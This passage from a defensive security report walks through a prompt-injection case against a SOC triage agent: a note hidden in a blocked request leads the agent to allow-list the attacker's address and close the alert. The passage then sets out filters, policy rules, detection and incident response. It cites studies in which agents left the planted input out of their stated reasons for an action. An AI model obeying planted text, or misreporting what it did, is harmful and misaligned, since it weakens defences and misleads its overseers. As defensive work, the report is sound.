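| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | 1 of 32, plus a false alarm on a harmless text |
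| Amazon Bedrock's filter | Not applicable, because it does not inspect tool results |

The one text that Azure caught contained the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Shah reports that the filters caught the same texts without the surrounding log format. They probably missed them inside logs because timestamps, service names and error messages made the planted instruction resemble ordinary repair advice. A buyer should therefore test a filter on complete log entries.

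Because the test used only 32 texts, Azure's true detection rate for similar attacks could be as high as 16%, which would still be poor. The test took place in April 2026, and the products may have improved since. Filters can also do better in other settings, as the detector did in Anthropic's adaptive coding test.

In a SOC, a filter that deletes suspicious text may delete evidence of the attack. The log should therefore keep the original entry, and the filter should send its warning to a person as well as the agent.

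Using a second model to judge the agent's actions has similar weaknesses. NVIDIA's team often got agents to cooperate by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging a problem. The team found model-based judges were also unreliable, because they tended to accept commands that looked like normal development work.

### A policy for the allow-list tool

Suppose the example company keeps the allow-list tool and puts a policy engine in front of it. The engine applies four rules:

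1. The call must name a single address. The engine refuses a range such as 203.0.113.0/24.
2. The entry expires after 24 hours, whatever duration the agent requests.
3. The engine searches the SIEM's alert history itself and refuses any address that appeared in an alert, open or closed, during the past 30 days.
4. If the call passes these checks, a person must approve it after seeing the raw source of the request.

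The expiry rule cuts the worst case for an entry that covers all 40 servers from 86,400 server-hours to 960. The entry can still last a day, which is much longer than many intruders need.

The single-address rule would still let an agent add 256 addresses in 256 calls, so the company should also limit how many of the agent's entries can be active at once.

Here are three requests that the engine might receive, again using addresses reserved for documentation.

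| Request | Single address? | No recent alert? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note from 203.0.113.7 claims that this address is an approved scanner | Yes | No, the note itself arrived in an alert | The engine refuses |
| The company's real scanner at 198.51.100.20 needs an exemption | Yes | No, its scan 12 days ago raised alerts | The engine refuses wrongly |
| A note from 203.0.113.7 says the scanner will use 192.0.2.44 tomorrow | Yes | Yes | Only the approver can stop it |

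The original attack fails even if nobody recognises the planted note. The engine uses only the alert history and the address, so better wording in the note would not help the attacker. This defence works only if the agent cannot delete or edit that history.

The policy wrongly refuses to exempt the real scanner. Companies exempt scanners because they set off alerts, so the alert rule blocks the most common legitimate request. A register of approved scanners, maintained by people and read-only for the agent, would work better. Ordinary software could then copy the register into the allow-list. The agent would need its own tool only for unregistered addresses that had raised no alerts. A triage agent should rarely encounter these, so the company might reasonably remove the tool.

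The request for 192.0.2.44 is the most dangerous because the address has no history. If the approver sees that the claim came from a blocked web request, they should find it easy to refuse. The decision is harder if the attacker sends a convincing support ticket in a supplier's name. The approver then has to contact the supplier using details already on file, since the ticket may contain the attacker's phone number.

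The company could add a rule that refuses any address taken from an outsider's text, like the rule Nikolaou and colleagues use for blocking. This would stop both versions of the attack if the harness tracks where each value came from. It would also refuse new addresses that honest suppliers send in tickets, so a person would have to add those directly.

A single customer often controls an enormous block of IPv6 addresses, the newer type of internet address, so an attacker can change address without changing connection. For IPv6, the engine should therefore check the alert history for the whole block.

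### When the approver gets tired

Approval works best when people rarely have to give it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* says routine approval "scales poorly" and "erodes vigilance".

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an approver catches 90% of bad requests when five requests arrive each day, but only 50% when 100 arrive. If an attacker gets three bad requests to that person, the probability that at least one is approved is $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$ at five requests a day and $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ at 100.

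An attacker may be able to keep the approver busy by sending many requests that lead the agent to seek approval. If the engine checks the alert history before applying its other rules, a flood of notes asking to exempt 203.0.113.7 never reaches the approver. For addresses with no alerts, the engine can group requests from the same source and stop accepting more after a refusal. Requests that nobody answers should expire.

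McKerchar advises companies to approve safe, frequent actions automatically and save human attention for rare and irreversible ones. He also argues that quick authentication lets a company demand approval more often. It may make each approval less effort, but it doesn't give the approver more time to read the request. The number of requests should depend on how many a person can investigate properly.

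### When the agent should act alone

The best argument for autonomy is that attacks can move faster than people can respond. McKerchar estimates that approving an action takes seconds to minutes if someone is available. An approver who answers in ten minutes may stop the average intruder in CrowdStrike's figures but will miss the fastest, who needed 27 seconds. At night, there may be nobody to approve the action.

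This argument applies mainly to actions that stop an attack. A company may need to isolate a machine within seconds, but it hardly ever needs to exempt an address from inspection that quickly. A sensible starting rule is therefore to let the agent apply reversible containment automatically but require approval before it loosens a control. Making a legitimate scanner wait an hour for an exemption is likely to do less harm than giving an attacker one immediately.

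That rule is too simple for coerced isolation. The company can reconnect a payment server in minutes but cannot recover every sale it lost. Isolating the machine that collects security logs is worse, because it looks like tighter security but leaves the SOC unable to see part of its network.

Automatic isolation therefore needs its own limits. Isolating a critical machine should require a person's approval. For other machines, the engine could require evidence from a source that outsiders cannot write to, such as security software on the affected machine. It could also limit isolation to five machines at a time and reconnect each one after 30 minutes unless a person extends the isolation.

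One false alarm affecting five machines would then cause at most 2.5 computer-hours of outage. An attacker who triggered another false alarm each time the machines returned could still cause 120 computer-hours of outage in a day, so a second isolation of the same machine should need approval. These limits would slow the response to a real emergency. If malware reached 50 machines, the agent would isolate five and wait for someone to authorise isolating the other 45. A company that fears ransomware more than outages might choose a higher limit.

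Nikolaou and colleagues are more cautious and require approval before any isolation. But they also require that every plan eventually isolate the machine, so that an attacker cannot use planted text to prevent it. This rule works once a person has confirmed the infection. If it applied permanently to all alerts, it would guarantee the outage that an attacker trying to force isolation wants.

The SANS and AWS guidance also recommends automatic circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a set limit. A breaker contains a misbehaving agent quickly, but an attacker may trigger the breaker on purpose to stop triage. The SOC needs enough staff, or a simpler automated process, to handle alerts while the agent is offline.

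The hardest decision is whether the agent should need approval to close alerts. Closing an alert weakens the company's defences, but making every closure wait for a person would defeat the purpose of the agent. The company could let the agent close low-severity alerts unless a separate detection has flagged the same address or machine. Independent alerts like these defeated Canale's adaptive attacker. If an attack raises only one alert, catching it would still depend on the agent's judgement.

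## Detect and undo an unauthorised change

Some coerced calls will get past the preventive limits, so the company also needs to detect and reverse bad changes. Suppose the example company has not yet put a policy engine in front of the allow-list tool. One night the agent reads a note in a blocked request from 203.0.113.7, adds that address to the allow-list and closes the alert.

### Why the change looks legitimate

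As with any confused deputy, the account and the request are both valid, so software that looks for stolen passwords or malware finds nothing. The SANS Institute, describing a conference session that AWS sponsored, compares a misbehaving agent to an insider threat. Insiders are also hard to investigate because their logins are genuine and only the effects of their actions are suspicious.

Cloud logs may identify the agent that made an unauthorised change but not the attacker behind it. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* explains that when an AI application makes a change, the log's source address and user agent fields point to the application, so neither contains the attacker's address.

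Many companies may not know that an agent was responsible. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents from humans. About 43% ran agents on shared service accounts, and 31% let them work under human identities. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it had an interest in worrying results. The 228 respondents assessed their own organisations, and nobody checked their answers. The figures on accounts are more credible than the 68%, because a respondent can look up which account an agent uses.

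### What to record

Saul (2025), who runs AWS's incident response team for customers, warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that evidence will not exist if nobody collected it before the incident. The company needs five records for each change the example agent makes.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The raw input as the model received it, with the source of each passage | Whether an outsider's text was in the context |
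| The tool call and its arguments | What the agent requested, which may differ from its later summary |
| The identity used, and the person or alert that started the run | Whether the change came from the agent, a colleague or a thief with the agent's key |
| The approval, and the text the approver saw | Whether a person agreed, and to what |
| The setting before and after | What changed, and what to restore |

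CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, adds changes to the agent's memory.

The agent's raw input is the record most likely to be missing. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, logs prompts and answers only if the customer turns logging on. AWS recommends doing so but accepts that some companies will refuse for privacy or legal reasons. Those reasons are weaker for a security agent, since most of what it reads is log data the company already keeps. The logged prompts can still contain secrets, such as a password someone typed into a username field, so few people should have access to them.

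The SANS and AWS guidance recommends sending every prompt, tool call and response to immutable storage. The agent's account should have at most the right to add new records there, and preferably no rights at all, because the harness can write the records instead.

### What the agent says about its own action

An analyst might ask the agent why it added the address. The model generates a new answer from a context that includes the planted note, so it may repeat the claim about an approved scanner.

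An explanation that an agent gives when it acts can also mislead. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, had agents in a simulated bank list the inputs behind each tool call before making it. In 54 runs with planted text, they counted four incidents that met their criteria for unauthorised action. In all four, the agent's list for that action left out the input containing the planted text, although two of the agents had cited it at an earlier step. The evidence is thin because all four incidents involved GPT-5.4 mini and the same bill-paying task. Even if the incidents were independent, four out of four would be consistent with a true omission rate as low as 40%.

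A second model that reads the logs can also make mistakes. Yun and colleagues gave two models the records of 64 saved actions and asked which earlier record the agent had cited. The agents used labels such as "in-3", and in 28 cases a reader needed a table linking labels to records. Without that table, the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a definite answer in 26 of the 28 cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 21.

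Sonnet's guess was right in 22 of those 26, but an investigator without the full record can't tell which 22. With the table, Sonnet gave supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple lookup program was right every time, with or without the table. The company should store the table with the logs, use ordinary software for the lookups and treat a model's reconstruction as a lead to check. Even a correct citation does not prove that the cited text caused the action, so the investigator still has to replay the alert.

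### Tracing the action back to the planted text

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the search. An investigator gives the software one suspicious tool call. The software goes back to the last user request before that call and links the tool calls in between, using the results and reasoning that led to each one. It then marks the calls whose action, target or limits go beyond the request and traces them to the outside content that triggered them.

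The tool call that raises suspicion may be the last of several. In the paper's example, a hostile web page gets an agent to register an attacker's access key for a code repository and later to clear its working memory. An auditor who notices only the cleared memory can trace the attack back to the key and revoke it.

The researchers mixed logs of successful benchmark attacks with 1,800 harmless requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. In 94.17% of cases, AgentTracer found where the planted text had entered, an improvement of 18% to 54% over earlier methods. This assumes that somebody has already noticed one bad call and that the attacker cannot edit the logs. The software also relies on the agent's recorded reasoning, which is generated text with the weaknesses just described. A triage agent is started by an alert, not a user's request, so the company would have to compare the agent's actions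 with its standing instructions instead, and the 94% figure may not hold there.

### Detection rules that do not depend on the model

The company can look for suspicious changes with ordinary rule-based software that reads the firewall's change log and the SIEM's alert history. Such software does not follow instructions planted in the data it reads. Its alarms should go to a person rather than to the agent, which might close them.

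| Rule | Legitimate events that also trigger it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An address joins an allow-list within 30 days of appearing in an alert | Exempting the company's scanner, or a customer the firewall blocked by mistake | A new address with no history |
| A firewall rule or allow-list becomes looser, and no approved change ticket predates it | Emergency repairs that staff document afterwards, mistyped ticket numbers | A change under a ticket that somebody tricked an approver into signing |
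| An alert closes within 30 minutes of a change to a related setting | An analyst finding a false alarm and exempting the address | A change made hours later |
| The live configuration differs from the approved copy | Approved changes missing from the copy, temporary entries, suppliers' updates | A change that somebody reverses between two checks |

The recent-alert rule will be noisy, though checking the register of approved scanners removes some of its false alarms.

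For the ticket rule, software needs a definition of "looser". Let $P_0$ be the traffic that gets through before the change and $P_1$ the traffic that gets through afterwards. The change loosens the firewall if

$$P_1 \setminus P_0 \neq \varnothing$$

which means that some traffic now gets through that the firewall used to stop. This definition catches the deletion of a blocking rule. It also catches a change in the order of rules, which matters because many firewalls apply the first rule that matches. For an allow-list, $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the traffic that skips inspection. The agent's account must not be able to approve tickets, or planted text could produce the paperwork as well as the change.

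Timing alone is not enough to connect a closed alert with a changed setting. If the agent closes 2,000 alerts a day, about 83 close within half an hour before or after any given change. Matching on the address cuts this number sharply, but it misses a note from 203.0.113.7 that asks the agent to exempt 192.0.2.44. If the harness records which alert started each run, the rule can match on the run instead and catch the change whether or not the addresses match. The window should also cover the time after the change, since the example agent closes the alert last.

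Comparing the current configuration with the approved one requires an approved copy that the agent cannot edit. A nightly backup is a poor choice because a coerced change would be in the backup by the next morning and would then be treated as approved.

Together, the rules could raise so many false alarms that staff miss the real case. If, for illustration, there were three false alarms a day and one coerced change a year, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would point to a real case. The company could wake somebody only when at least two rules match the same change, and leave the other alarms until morning. The example entry matches three: a recent alert, no ticket and a closed alert from the same run. The drawback is that a change that matches only one rule may stay in place overnight.

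The SANS and AWS guidance also recommends learning each agent's normal behaviour, collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. Help Net Security objects that the riskiest agents keep running during that month. A behavioural model may also fail to flag a new allow-list entry from an agent that adds them regularly.

### Contain the agent

The SANS and AWS guidance has containment act on four layers at once, as Help Net Security reports:

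- **Credentials:** revoke them and suspend the agent's sessions.
- **Network:** block outbound traffic.
- **Tools:** disable them and freeze the agent's state.
- **Data:** restrict access and log more.

Acting on all four makes sense because each covers a gap in another. For example, disabling the tools in the harness does not stop a thief who has copied the service account's key, and revoking a key may leave an open session working. AWS has a commercial interest here, since *Agentic security* promotes the company's own detection products alongside the guidance.

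Saul warns that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker. If the agent shares its service account with the backup system, revoking the key stops the backups too. He recommends deciding in advance what the options are, what harm each would do to the business and who may accept that harm. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) similarly argues that a company should specify recovery when it deploys an agent. The sample chart of roles in CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, while an engineer does the work and the legal team advises. All of them may be asleep at 02:15, so the company has to delegate that authority beforehand to the analyst on call or to software.

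Some companies could not carry out even the first step. IDC (2026), a market research firm that sells technology advice, reports that 35% of security leaders cannot shut down a rogue agent and 60% lack basic containment controls.

### The order of the response

1. **Suspend the agent and revoke its credentials.** If the company repairs the allow-list first, the agent may read the same note and add the address again. Suspending is better than destroying the machine it runs on, because the machine may hold the only copy of the context. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 42% of organisations said they terminate the computing environment, which stops the agent but may lose that evidence.

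2. **Restore the last approved setting.** Software should save the current setting and then apply the approved copy. The agent should not do this itself, and may be unable to. ASD (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, describes an AI assistant that removed a stranger from a gym class's waiting list, with no attacker involved, and could not reverse the change. The company should also review every other call the agent made after reading the note.

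3. **Examine the traffic during the exposure.** Investigators search the web server's own logs for commands, new accounts and outbound connections. They also cut any connection still open from 203.0.113.7, since some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections.

4. **Preserve the inputs.** The company copies the original log entry, the model's context and the labels that link them, before anyone cleans up. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives the reason: a repair can erase the evidence needed to reconstruct the incident. The earlier steps do not delete any inputs, so this one can wait a few minutes, but it has to come before anybody removes a note or clears a memory.

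5. **Check memory and configuration.** *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how a partial rollback can mislead an agent. The agent scans a code repository after a clean-up and records it as safe. Somebody then restores the older, malicious files but keeps the agent's later state, so the agent may release them as verified. The example company has the same problem if it repairs the allow-list but leaves the agent's comment that 203.0.113.7 is an approved scanner.

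6. **Check the agents that read its output.** Another agent may have copied the comment into a ticket or acted on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* measures whether a rollback is complete by everything that investigators find to have descended from the bad item, and asks them to record what they could not check.

*AIR* (2026) instead builds detection, containment and recovery into the agent's own loop. This could be faster, but it relies partly on the agent's reasoning, which the planted text may already have corrupted. The response to a coerced agent should therefore start outside that agent.

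CoSAI recommends rotating keys and validating the system before it returns to service. For the example agent, validation should test the note that worked and several rewordings of it. If any of them still works, the agent should return to service without the allow-list tool.

### The example as a timeline

The times here are invented. The detection software runs every minute, and the company has authorised it to suspend the agent and remove a new allow-list entry when at least two rules match.

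| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:13 | The firewall blocks a request from 203.0.113.7 and raises an alert |
| 02:14 | The agent adds the address to the allow-list and closes the alert |
| 02:15 | Three rules match; software suspends the agent, revokes its key and pages the analyst on call |
| 02:16 | Software saves the current allow-list and restores the approved one |
| 02:40 | The analyst reopens the alert and finds four uninspected requests in the web server's log, none of which succeeded |
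| 03:10 | The analyst copies the log entry and the model's context to the evidence store |
| 03:30 | The analyst finds the agent's comment about an approved scanner and marks it as false |
| 09:00 | The team checks other agents and tickets for the same claim |

Removing the entry automatically is a reasonable risk, because a mistake only means the firewall inspects a legitimate scanner for a few hours. Suspending the agent is more disruptive, because alerts pile up until somebody restarts it. That is another reason to require two matching rules.

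The SANS and AWS guidance measures exposure in "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it, which here is two minutes. If the company relied on a weekly review of the allow-list instead, an entry added just after a review would last seven days, or 10,080 minutes. An entry added at a random moment would last three and a half days on average.

If the rules could only page an analyst, and the analyst removed the entry at 02:40, the exposure would last 26 minutes. That is only three minutes shorter than CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes, and the fastest intruder could have moved to another system before the rules ran. The traffic therefore still needs to be examined, even when the change is detected early.

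### Stored evidence can coerce another agent

The case file now contains the note that coerced the first agent. If the analyst asks a second agent to summarise the case, that agent, which may have more powerful tools, reads the note too. The original log entry also stays in the SIEM, where a later search could return it.

The company should keep the original text in an evidence store that its agents cannot search, and put only a plain description and a reference number in the case. It should flag the SIEM entry so the harness can leave it out of search results. If a model has to read the text, it should do so in a fresh session without write tools, and nobody should pass its output to an agent that has them.

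The same care applies when evidence leaves the team. CoSAI advises companies to feed material from incidents into later training and monitoring tools, which is sensible but can pass the planted text on to them. The frozen copy of the agent also needs a warning label, because anyone who restarts the agent from that copy to save time will restore the attacker's note to its context.
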